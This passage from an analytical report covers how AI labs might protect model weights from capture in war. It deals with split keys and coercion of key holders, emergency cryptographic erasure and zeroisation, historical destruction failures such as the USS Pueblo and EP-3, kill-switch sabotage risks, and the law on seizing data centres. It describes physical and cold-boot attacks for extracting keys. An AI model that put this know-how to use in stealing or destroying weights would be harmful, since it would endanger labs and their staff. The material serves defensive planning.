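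The captor can also call the other holders and threaten to kill their colleague unless they send their shares. The holders should agree in advance to refuse every request while one of them is missing, but few people could keep that promise if the hostage were a close friend. It helps if some holders are institutions abroad, such as a bank or law firm, whose staff have never met the hostage. As soon as someone disappears, the remaining holders should replace the key and the shares, as after any capture.

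These arrangements protect staff only if the captor knows about them and believes them. Banks post notices that employees cannot open a time-locked safe, and a lab could publish a similar statement without naming the key holders. The machines could also display a notice at every unlock attempt that unlocking requires approval from another country. Some captors will be violent anyway. Captors at Zaporizhzhia wanted confessions and cooperation as well as information, and no way of storing keys would have prevented the violence.

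A duress code, which looks like a normal password but silently warns colleagues, can gain time. It can also get someone killed if the captor notices, especially if the code wipes data as the captor watches, so nobody should have to use one.

Splitting keys doesn't protect what researchers know, so the lab can protect that knowledge only by keeping them out of the enemy's reach. The lab should tell all staff in writing that, if captured, they may say whatever they must to stay alive, and it should design its security assuming they will.

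## Destroying weights and keys before capture

Evacuating a lab's staff leaves its machines and drives behind. Locking the site protects the weights only while the keys stay out of the enemy's reach, so a lab that expects to lose a building for good may prefer to erase the data in it. If erasure works, nobody can rebuild the model from what remains on the site.

Encryption makes destroying weights far quicker than burning papers or smashing equipment. But trained people have often failed at emergency destruction, sometimes when they had plenty of time, and a lab could repeat most of their mistakes.

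### The order of work

Finding every copy of the weights can take days, so the lab has to make an inventory before a crisis and keep it up to date. Copies may be in central storage, on the flash drives inside each server, in backups, and on a test machine that an engineer set up months ago. The table lists what to do once the order comes. Its times are estimates for a large site, since no lab appears to have published measurements.

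| Step | What it removes | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off automatic restarts and stop the models | The chance that a machine reloads the weights | A few minutes |
| Overwrite the memory of accelerators and servers | Readable weights and stray keys | Under a minute, on all machines at once |
| Destroy the site's keys | Access to every encrypted file | Seconds |
| Order the drives to erase themselves | Data that somebody stored unencrypted | Minutes for flash drives, up to a day for hard disks |
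| Cut the power | Whatever is still in working memory | Seconds to minutes |
| Shred the drives | Anything the drives failed to erase | Days |

Cluster management software treats a stopped server as a fault, so it may automatically restart the server, fetch the key and reload the weights while the operators are busy elsewhere.

Overwriting the memory is very fast. A recent accelerator has about 192 gigabytes of memory and can write roughly 8,000 gigabytes a second, so filling the memory with zeros takes

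192 / 8,000 = 0.024 seconds

A server's ordinary memory is slower, but wiping two terabytes at 200 gigabytes a second still takes only ten seconds. The crew should wipe the memory before destroying the keys, because machines that are already running no longer need the keys.

The crew cuts the power late in the sequence because drives need electricity to erase themselves. Batteries and generators take over within seconds of losing the grid, so the crew needs a switch that cuts those too. If soldiers are two minutes away, one person can destroy the keys while another cuts the power. This leaves the drives unerased, but if the encryption is sound, their data is unreadable without the keys.

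Shredding is a last resort because it is slow. The 100-megawatt site in the earlier example has 12,600 accelerator trays. If each tray contains four drives, the site has about 50,000, and two shredders that each take one drive every ten seconds would need 70 hours to destroy them all. The crew should shred only the drives that once held unencrypted weights or that did not respond to the erase command.

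### Cryptographic erasure

A 32-byte key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. A billion computers that each tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁴² years to try them all. Wiping the key is therefore as effective as wiping two terabytes of encrypted weights. It also makes any encrypted copy that a thief took earlier useless, which shredding the drives that hold the weights cannot do.

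Large systems usually encrypt one key with another. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key, which can then be stored on the same drive as the weights. Destroying the wrapping key makes the data key and the weights unreadable, as long as no server has kept an unencrypted copy of the data key.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current American guidance. NIST published it in September 2025 as Revision 2 of SP 800-88, replacing an edition from 2014. It defines three levels of erasure by how hard the data would be to recover. Clearing a drive prevents recovery with ordinary software, purging should prevent it even in a well-equipped laboratory, and destruction also makes the drive unusable. An AI lab facing an army needs at least a purge, and cryptographic erasure, which wipes the keys to encrypted data, can count as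 one. According to NIST (2025), the new edition refers readers to outside standards for most other methods, but gives fuller advice on wiping keys and on when to rely on keys managed outside the device.

BitRaser's *NIST 800-88 R2 Media Sanitization Guidelines*, a summary by a company that sells erasure software, covers the main conditions for erasing data by destroying its encryption key. All the data must have been encrypted, the key must have no backup, and the wrapping keys used to encrypt it must also be destroyed. An AI lab could accidentally fail to meet any of these conditions.

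Weights can end up on a drive unencrypted when a server crashes and saves the contents of its memory for engineers to study, or when someone converts a model to a new format and forgets to delete the temporary file. Encrypting the drive later may not remove these copies, because a flash drive writes new data to fresh cells and may leave the old data in cells that normal software cannot reach. Only the drive's own erase command erases those cells, provided the manufacturer implemented it correctly.

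Forgotten keys are harder to find than forgotten weights because they are so small. One may be in an old backup, on a smart card in a safe or in an engineer's notes. If every copy of a model uses the same key, wiping that key at the threatened site achieves little, because the lab must keep it elsewhere to decrypt the backup abroad. An enemy could keep the captured drives for years and try to get the key from its holders. The lab should therefore encrypt each copy under a different key, so that it can destroy one site's key and still decrypt the other copies.

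The encryption also has to work as advertised. In 2018, researchers at Radboud University found they could read several popular self-encrypting drives without the password because the manufacturers had made design mistakes. A lab can reduce this risk by encrypting the weights itself before writing them to the drive.

### Zeroisation

A lab should keep its most important keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key without letting it out. Wiping the secrets in such a device is called zeroisation. The American standard for these devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels of security, according to NIST.

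*Tidying Up*, an engineering article on wiping secrets from chips, summarises what the standard requires. The device must overwrite every secret with zeros, ones or random data, then treat the wiped values as inaccessible. It must also erase checksums, short numbers calculated from a secret to detect errors, because they could help someone work out the secret. Finally, it must show the user whether the wipe finished, which would help an operator who has only a minute to decide whether to leave.

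At Level 3 and above, the module must also wipe its secrets when it detects tampering, as SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* notes. This protects a key even if nobody had time to order a wipe. But a captor who doesn't open the module won't trigger the wipe, and if the servers are still running, they can keep getting keys from it. Tamper detection is therefore a poor replacement for an order to wipe, though it can serve as a backup.

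A site normally has several modules so that one failure doesn't stop the service, and administrators keep backups of their contents. The crew has to wipe every module and every backup.

### What may survive

In 2008, a team led by Princeton researchers showed that ordinary computer memory keeps its contents for seconds or longer after losing power. When they chilled the chips to about −50°C with an upturned can of compressed air, the chips lost less than 1% of their bits after ten minutes without power. The team could move the cold chips to another computer and recover encryption keys from them.

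This would be harder with an accelerator, because its memory sits in the same package as the processor. An attacker could not unplug the memory and would probably have to restart the accelerator with different software before the data faded. On the newest accelerators, which can keep the weights encrypted in memory, the leftover data would be unreadable without a key inside the chip. Overwriting the memory before cutting the power is worth the extra minute because it removes most of the risk.

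Other versions of the model are a bigger worry. Training leaves behind many checkpoints, and the later ones may be nearly as good as the finished model. Labs also make compressed versions and fine-tuned versions, which are trained a little further for a particular task. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen shrinks a two-terabyte model to half a terabyte, often with only a small loss of quality. Any of these versions would satisfy a captor, and an inventory that lists only the released model could miss most of the copies.

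Some copies of the weights are in buildings the lab doesn't control. A cloud provider may keep several copies of each file to guard against disk failure, and the lab's staff cannot walk in and wipe them. The best protection is for the lab to manage the encryption key and release it only while the provider needs it. Even then, somebody at the provider's site has to shut down the running machines.

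Cloud key services also have safeguards against accidental deletion, which can delay a lab that needs to destroy its keys quickly. Amazon's service normally makes a customer wait at least seven days before it deletes a key. The customer can disable the key at once, but the key still exists, and a government with power over the provider might have it re-enabled. A lab should find out beforehand whether its contract allows immediate deletion and whom to call at night.

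Nobody can prove that no copy of the weights survives. A lab can prove that it has a file by answering questions about the contents, but there is no equivalent test for not having one. In 2010, the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a partial solution in which an outsider fills a device of known size with random data and asks for all of it back. If the device returns everything, it had no room left for anything else. This can show that a particular drive was erased, but not that nobody copied it before then.

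The risk that a copy survives grows with the number of copies. If a lab has 20 copies and an independent 99% chance of erasing each one, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 100 copies, it is 63%. Deleting surplus copies in peacetime probably reduces the risk more than buying better destruction equipment.

### Hardware that never releases the weights

An accelerator protects the secrets it holds much less well than a hardware security module does. It sits in an open tray with hoses and cables attached, and technicians regularly replace parts, so a device that wiped itself whenever someone touched the case would disrupt routine maintenance.

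In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company showed how someone with physical access to a server can defeat confidential computing. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device they built for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. With it they extracted secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove that they are running in protected mode. They could then fake that proof, including for work on Nvidia accelerators. Intel and AMD do not claim that their products protect against physical attacks of this kind.

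A captor could use such a forged proof to obtain the key from a key server. The forgery is useless if the lab has already destroyed the site's key. This is a strong reason not to leave locked machines connected to a key server that still responds to their requests.

Several lists of desired security measures include better hardware. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted in 2026 ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities in AI security, and a tamper-resistant module built to protect weights eighth. Ideally, such a module would do all the calculations that involve the weights and output only the results. A large model needs more than a dozen accelerators, so the sealed module would have to be at least the size of a couple of servers, with cooling pipes running through its wall.

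RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes protecting a whole building in this way. It describes SL5 sites that only run finished models. Strict partitions separate the parts of the system, and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, limit what can leave. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. RAND thinks such sites could be built today with proven technology, but they would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they would not suit most uses.

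A diode can stop a hacker from pulling the weights out over a network, but it does much less against soldiers who can take the machines apart. These sites would therefore still need keys that the crew or the hardware can wipe. Automatic wiping can also be triggered by a false alarm. If each of 50,000 accelerators averaged one false tamper alarm every thousand years, the site would have about 50 a year. That would be tolerable if each alarm wiped one machine's key and the machine could reload from elsewhere, but not if it wiped the only copy of a model.

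### Four attempts at emergency destruction

No lab is publicly known to have erased its weights to keep them from an advancing army. The closest cases involve the destruction of papers, code machines, laptops and vehicles. Data is easier to make unreadable than any of these, but the staff erasing it would face similar confusion.

| Case | Time available | What staff had to destroy | What the other side got | Main cause |
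|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Pueblo*, 1968 | 20 to 40 minutes | Documents, code machines and keys | 50% to 80% of the documents and nearly all the equipment | No organised plan, unsuitable tools and surplus material |
| Tehran embassy, 1979 | Three or four hours | Secret files | Many files, some rebuilt from shreds | No published inquiry seems to have settled it |
| EP-3 aircraft, 2001 | 55 minutes | Keys, computers, tapes and documents | Two sensitive computers and many documents | Poor training |
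| Kabul embassy, 2021 | Less than two days | Weapons and armoured vehicles | 26% of the protective equipment and 63% of the vehicles | Untested plan and missing tools |

North Korean forces captured the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, on 23 January 1968. The US National Security Agency's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment* examines the loss. The crew received an early order to prepare to destroy secret material but did not begin until the North Koreans opened fire. They burned papers in two or three bins and packed others to throw overboard. When they ran out of weighted bags, they used laundry bags and mattress covers, but only one bag went into the sea.

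The USS *Pueblo* had fire axes, sledgehammers, two slow shredders and a small incinerator, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Pueblo Scapegoat*. The crew hammered on the fronts of rack-mounted machines, which jammed them in place and left most of the parts inside undamaged. The NSA estimated that the crew made only about 5% of the equipment unusable. Data centre staff attacking servers with hammers could easily make the same mistake.

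Much of what the *Pueblo* lost did not need to be on board, including duplicate manuals, reports about other parts of the world, and keys for November and December 1967 that the crew should already have destroyed. The authorisation to destroy the keys never reached the crew because the post office returned it, but navy rules required them to go ahead without it. Headquarters assumed that the old keys were gone and did not check which messages they exposed. Old checkpoints are the obvious equivalent in a lab, since everybody may assume that somebody else deleted them.

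An American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter on 1 April 2001 and landed on the Chinese island of Hainan 29 minutes later. The crew stayed on board for about another 26 minutes. The US Navy and NSA's secret *EP-3 Damage Assessment*, made public with The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive.

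The main tool on the EP-3 was a blunt hatchet about 16 inches long. The crew also battered equipment with the metal box that held the keys, until the box sprang open and they had to gather the keys up again. While the pilots were struggling to fly the plane, someone passed their emergency checklists back for destruction. Nobody told one officer that the pilot had decided to land. He expected a crash into the sea, so he had secret documents packed in a cabinet to sink with the aircraft.

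China got two computers with software for analysing intercepted signals. The crew had thrown one on the floor and stowed the other undamaged. When the Americans got the machines back, the hard drives were shattered, and tests showed that the crew's efforts could not have caused the damage. The investigators believed that Chinese experts had copied the drives before breaking them. Only one of the 24 crew members had ever done a destruction drill in flight, and eight had received no training at all. The squadron's emergency plan was on board, but nobody consulted it.

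The keys were much better protected than the equipment. The EP-3 crew threw most of them out of the plane, and within 15 hours of the landing the United States had replaced every key except one used worldwide for satellite navigation. The investigators rated the damage to American codes as low and the damage to tactical eavesdropping as medium. They recommended relying more on encryption and fast overwriting than on physical destruction. NSA had similarly concluded after the *Pueblo*'s capture that code machines will sometimes fall into enemy hands and that changing keys often should keep messages safe.

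A lab can follow this advice only in part. Changing a key protects future messages but not weights on a drive that the enemy already has, so the lab must destroy the old key before the enemy gets it. The *Pueblo* case also shows that a hidden leak can undo this protection. NSA judged in 1969 that the captured code machines posed little threat without the keys. Mobley (2015), in *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo*, points out that the investigators did not know about the Walker spy ring, which had begun passing American keys to the Soviet Union in 1967. A lab that doesn't know a spy has copied its last key will likewise wrongly believe that wiping the key has made it safe.

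The staff of the American embassy in Tehran seem to have had a similar false confidence. Students occupied the compound on 4 November 1979. Tom Ahern, the CIA's station chief, recalls in the CIA's *444 Days in Tehran* that the takeover took three or four hours, and that he checked that everything classified was destroyed before he opened the door. But the students still found many files, and the Taipei Times (2016) says they pieced some of them together from shreds. The files revealed CIA attempts to recruit Iranian politicians, and Massoumeh Ebtekar, the students' spokeswoman at the time, later defended publishing them. Brangham, in *What Became of the Former U.S. Embassy in Tehran*, describes seeing one of the published volumes but is more cautious about how many pages came from shreds.

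CIA's *Iran* (1981) attributes the embassy seizure to Iran's political turmoil and notes that the militants released captured documents at intervals to keep the public interested. The staff presumably started destroying them too late, had too much paper or shredded it too coarsely. Deleting a computer file can similarly fail to destroy it, because deletion usually removes only the file's entry in an index and leaves the contents on the drive.

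The embassy in Kabul began its final evacuation on the afternoon of 14 August 2021 and finished on the morning of 16 August. The State Department Office of Inspector General (OIG)'s *Management Assistance Report* (2024) covers weapons and vehicles and contains little about how the embassy handled its data, but its findings on planning still apply. Security staff intended to burn the vehicles they could not take, but the military forbade it because fires might provoke hostile forces and smoke would hinder evacuation flights. Staff had also planned to crush vehicles but did not buy the heavy machinery in time. They had no precise timings for any step. An earlier OIG review had found that the embassy had an approved emergency plan but was not ready to carry it out.

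The American embassy in Addis Ababa learned how long it takes to destroy one armoured vehicle only when staff ran a drill. A lab should time its own destruction sequence on real machines, and ask the fire brigade, the landlord and any soldiers guarding the site whether they would object to any step. The embassy in Kyiv did not have to destroy its weapons and armoured vehicles because it moved them all out of Ukraine before or during its evacuation, which ended nine days before the full-scale invasion.

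### Erasing one site or the last copy

Under the invented figures used earlier, a 0.25% chance of capture is enough to justify erasing a threatened site if a good copy survives abroad. The last crew can therefore erase the site as they leave, without waiting for proof that soldiers are coming.

The order should allow erasure only after staff at the other site report that they have recently restored the model and received correct answers from it. Otherwise the lab might erase its last working copy without knowing it.

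Erasing the last copy would cost $2 billion in the same example, and there is often a better choice. Suppose the only copy is encrypted on drives that the lab cannot move. The crew can clear the memory and wipe the local key, while five holders in other countries each keep a share of the key. The enemy gets drives it cannot read. If the lab recovers the building after a ceasefire, three of the five holders can rebuild the key and restore the model. If the site has a backup, the lab should instead leave no other copy of the site's key.

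If a split key is kept, the enemy has years to find the holders. For a model whose capture would endanger very many people, the lab may not want to take that risk and can ask the holders to destroy their shares. With three-of-five sharing, the key is gone once any three have done so. If each holder independently has a 90% chance of receiving and obeying the request, the chance that at least three do is about 99%. But nobody can check whether a holder kept a copy, so from the start the lab should choose people and institutions it would trust to destroy their shares completely.

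Some people would never erase the last copy of a model's weights, because the warning might be false and the loss is permanent. Others would erase it early if the model could help an enemy build weapons. They disagree partly about whether an enemy who captured the encrypted weights could eventually decrypt them, either by breaking the encryption or by getting the keys from the people who hold them. For most models, the case for keeping the last copy is more convincing, since captured weights lose value each month they stay encrypted.

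### Sabotage, accident and blackmail

A system that can wipe a model in seconds is dangerous to its owner. A hacker, an angry employee or a software fault could trigger it, and a criminal could demand money not to use it.

How serious this is depends mostly on whether another copy survives. In an invented example, a site has a 0.1% chance of capture each year, capture would cost $20 billion, and a destruction switch would work 80% of the time. The switch then saves

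0.1% × 80% × $20 billion = $16 million a year

Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that somebody triggers the switch wrongly. With a good copy abroad, the mistake costs $50 million, so the average yearly loss is $0.5 million and the switch is clearly worth having. If the site has the only copy, the mistake costs $2 billion and the average yearly loss is $20 million, which is more than the switch saves.

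Keeping copies at several sites also weakens blackmail. A lab can refuse to pay a criminal who threatens to wipe one of three sites, because the loss would cause only a brief disruption, but someone able to wipe the only copy of a model could demand hundreds of millions of dollars. This is a good reason never to build one master switch for every site. Each site should have its own switch and keys, and sites should install new versions of the erasure software on different days, so that one fault cannot wipe them all.

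The switch also adds less danger than it first seems to, because a hacker who has taken over a lab's key servers can already delete the keys, and criminal gangs regularly encrypt companies' files and demand payment to restore them. The switch should not, however, give attackers an easier way in. A physical control inside the building, off the network and needing two people, would meet that standard. It is useless once everyone has left, but staff who have a copy abroad can erase the site on their way out. A remote command can then be limited to locking the machines, which can be reversed.

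Extra safeguards can also stop the switch from working when the lab needs it. A ten-minute countdown gives staff time to cancel a false alarm, but soldiers who arrive in the ninth minute can cancel it too. For a site with a copy abroad, the countdown should be very short or absent, because the lab can restore the weights after a mistaken wipe. A better safeguard is to have the machines test the switch regularly with a dummy key. The EP-3 investigators also recommended listing the equipment that crews should not wipe too early, since the plane's encrypted radio was its only secure link to headquarters. A lab crew will need working telephones and door locks until the last person is out.

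A captor who finds only erased drives may punish the staff still in the building. North Korea held the crew of the USS *Pueblo* for eleven months after seizing the ship. Staff therefore need permission to leave while the drives are still erasing.

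## What governments and occupiers may lawfully take

A lab's right to erase its own weights depends on who is about to take them. The laws of war don't require an owner to leave property intact for an approaching enemy, but if a lab's own government has ordered it to hand over its drives, that government may prosecute whoever wipes them. The law also affects earlier decisions, such as which customers share a lab's building and whether a foreigner may hold a share of a key.

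### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict divides objects into military objectives, which an army may attack, and civilian objects, which are everything else. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective as an object whose "nature, location, purpose or use" makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the treaty, but the definition binds them as customary law, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis in the American online law journal Just Security.

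Whether a data centre is a lawful target usually depends on its use, meaning what the site does now, and its purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with it later. Storing intelligence, planning operations and running AI for the armed forces all count as military use. A contract between the owner and an army is not enough, because the site itself must serve the military. If a lab trained a model at one site and the army now runs it at another, the first site is not a target for that reason alone, but it could become one if engineers there were training the army's next version.

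Attackers can easily abuse the idea of purpose, since almost any AI data centre could start running military software tomorrow. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that a commander needs reliable evidence, not just a possibility, that the enemy will use the object. The United States also holds that an army may attack property whose revenue sustains the enemy's war effort, such as oil for export, but most states and commentators reject this. If the US view became the general rule, an enemy might argue that a lab with large foreign sales was a target even if it had no military customers.

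Most lawyers treat a building as one object, so a single military customer can make all of it a military objective. A minority would protect the civilian part if an attacker can identify and hit only the military part. A drone cannot hit just one rack, so for most data centres both views lead to the same result. An attacker must, however, assess each building on a campus separately.

The attack must also be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians and civilian property must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of a building that is itself a military objective, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does. Both sides count harm to the people inside and physical harm elsewhere, such as the deaths of patients because a hospital lost its records, but not mere inconvenience.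 Lawyers have not settled whether data is an object, so the loss of a lab's only copy of its weights might count for no more than the loss of the drives that held it.

They also disagree about backups. Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes argues that if the military can carry on from another site, hitting the first one gives the attacker a smaller military advantage and so justifies less harm to civilians. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), holds that an attacker must assess the advantage without regard to backups. If Just Security is right, a building whose military tenant has good backups is slightly better protected in law than one whose tenant lacks them.

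### Were the March strikes legal?

Lawyers disagree about whether Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres were lawful. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes. It reports no public sign that the sites served military AI, and argues that even if they did, a physical attack on a building of mostly civilian servers risks being indiscriminate. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful.

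Others are more cautious. Just Security's analysis concludes that a definitive judgment is impossible because nobody outside knows what ran in the buildings. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that there would be a serious case for attacking a data centre that sustained military intelligence or targeting, but notes that the public record does not establish such use. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, says data centres should not be lawful targets. It also wants operators to separate military from civilian work so that their data centres don't become lawful targets, which suggests that its position is partly a hope about how the law will develop.

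The cautious view is more convincing on shared buildings, since the argument from indiscriminate effects would protect almost any military server that had enough civilian neighbours. But Iran's stated reason is hard to defend on any view. Iranian media said the attack was meant to identify the role of the data centres. An attacker has to establish that role before attacking and, if in doubt, presume that the site is civilian. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, but Moffet and Travers had too little information to judge those strikes.

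A lab can improve its legal position by keeping military work out of the buildings that serve the public. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick et al., 2026) also advises companies to publicise the civilian nature of their sites and the harm an attack would do, because the law requires attackers to take foreseeable harm into account. This helps only against an enemy that cares about the law, and one that doesn't could use the same information to choose the target where an attack would do the most harm.

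Employees are civilians, and an army may not target them unless they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's test, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause military harm, would cause that harm directly and is designed to help one side against the other. Maintaining chillers would almost certainly not meet this test. Hickey and colleagues warn that an enemy might argue that an engineer meets it by refining a model to pick out military targets.

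### What an occupier may take

The law of occupation also applies once an army has effective control of the territory, a test ComplexDiscovery explains in its account of a legal exercise about an occupier that collects data. That law's main rules on property are in the *Regulations Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), usually called the Hague Regulations.

| Property | What the occupier may do | Conditions |
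|---|---|---|
| Private property in general | Not confiscate it | None |
| Goods and services the army needs | Requisition them | A local commander's authority, demands in proportion to the country's resources, and payment |
| Private equipment for sending news or carrying people and goods, and munitions | Seize it | Return it and settle compensation at the peace |
| Movable state property useful in war | Take it | No duty to return it or pay |

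These rules fit a lab's hardware fairly well. The negotiators of 1907 had telegraphs in mind, but network equipment also transmits news. An army that needed documents translated could requisition computing time and pay for it. Shipping the accelerators home for a national AI programme would go beyond the needs of the occupying army. After the Second World War, a court in Singapore considered a similar case, Japan's seizure of private oil installations in Sumatra. According to the judgment in the ICRC's casebook, Japan took them as part of a larger plan to supply its forces and civilians at home and abroad. The court ruled for the oil companies.

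These rules fit model weights much less well than physical property. An occupier that copies weights leaves the owner's files in place, so it could argue that it has confiscated nothing. The duty to return seized property also assumes that returning it restores the owner's position. According to Australia's military manual, quoted by Helou (2018) in *Customary IHL*, seizure transfers possession but not ownership. That distinction does little to protect the owner if the occupier returns the drives but keeps a copy.

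It is also unclear whether weights could count as munitions. A model that finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them looks like a weapon, but the same weights also have civilian uses, such as helping children with school essays. The Singapore court refused to treat oil still in the ground as munitions, partly because an army could not use it until it was extracted and refined. A lab could make the same argument about encrypted weights, but it would not be very convincing for weights already running on a server.

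The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids coercing civilians for information, so an occupier may not threaten an engineer to get a key. The occupier may compel adults to do some work, such as keeping public utilities running, but not to take part in military operations. Russia's treatment of the staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant shows how little a captive can rely on these rules. The rules may be most useful after the war, when the owner claims compensation.

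The law gives a lab a reason to act early. The law of war allows an owner to erase its own data before the enemy controls the site. Under occupation, the occupying army may issue security rules and punish sabotage, so it could lawfully imprison an engineer who wipes the machines.

### The Defense Production Act

The US government's strongest power over a lab's output comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, require it to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government often uses the law to prioritise its orders, but has barely used the allocation power since the 1950s.

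On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk. According to Lawfare, by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and chosen the supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Reuters, reports that President Trump declined in June to rule out using the DPA against Anthropic.

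No court ruled on the threat, so its legal strength is uncertain. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two demands the government could have made. It could have demanded the existing model without the contractual limits, which Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad language on allocation arguably supports. Or it could have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safeguards. That looks much more like ordering a new product, and by default the regulations let companies reject orders for items they do not supply.

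That exception could matter in a war, because most frontier labs sell answers from their models and not the weights. A lab ordered to deliver its weights could argue that it has never supplied such a product. The government could reply that it was allocating an existing resource. Rozenshtein expects a company in this position to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, because wilful disobedience is a crime with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

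Congress let the DPA's general power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled in the *Youngstown* case that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The military conscription law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain defence orders. Congress wrote that provision for factories and mines, and nobody has tested it on an AI model.

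Even Title I may not be available when a government wants it. The president signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September, according to The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). It extends the DPA only until 11 December 2026, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The DPA also lapsed for some weeks in late 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A bill in Congress would renew the act until 2031 but allow Title I orders only in a declared national, natural-disaster or public-health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A war would presumably bring such a declaration, so the change would mainly limit orders in peacetime disputes like the one in February.

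Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can also declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. This could stop a lab from sending weights to a foreign partner or freeze a foreign investor's stake, but it does not let the government confiscate an American company's own property. The law exempts informational materials, and it is unclear whether weights qualify.

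### The export order of June 2026

Export controls had a faster effect than the DPA. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could access its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Officials had reportedly heard that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

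On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on that model. It ended the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

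Companies often receive private letters of this kind about chip exports to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the department's powers.

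In June, the government removed two leading Anthropic models from the market within a day by controlling who could use them, without taking anything from the company. A similar order during a war could also disrupt a lab's evacuation plan. If the order covered the weights, the lab would need a licence to send a new copy abroad. Foreign engineers at the lab's head office might also have to stop work on the models just when the lab needed them to carry out the plan.

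### Britain's emergency law

Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has a much more explicit power to take property. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations if war or terrorism threatens serious damage to the country's security. The regulations may allow officials to requisition, confiscate or destroy property, "with or without compensation". They lapse within seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

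An American lab could argue for weeks about whether an old law on factories covers its weights. A British lab would have a weaker argument about the scope of the power, and would instead have to argue that the measure failed the act's requirement to be necessary and proportionate. The British powers are also largely untested, since governments did not use them even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### When the host state wants the site

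A lab's data centre abroad is subject to the laws of both the host state and the lab's home country. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that host states, including close allies, may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. A host state could also requisition the building in an emergency or nationalise the local company. International law generally permits nationalisation if it serves a public purpose, does not discriminate and comes with compensation.

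Keeping the decryption key abroad prevents a host government from reading stored weights, but the government could still arrest the local manager and hold them until headquarters sends the key. Headquarters might then face an American order not to send it, and the company would break one country's law whatever it did. The local manager should have no power to unlock anything, and should have a letter from the company that explains this. These measures would not rule out an arrest, but they would help a lawyer argue that the manager cannot comply.

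A contract with the host government can reduce these risks. It can give the lab the right to be notified before officials enter, to have time to shut down the machines, and to take away its keys. It can also require disputes to go to arbitrators in another country. Hickey and colleagues note that many arbitration bodies can order urgent interim measures before the full tribunal is formed, and that more than 170 countries have joined the convention on enforcing arbitration awards. But states may still claim immunity for their assets.

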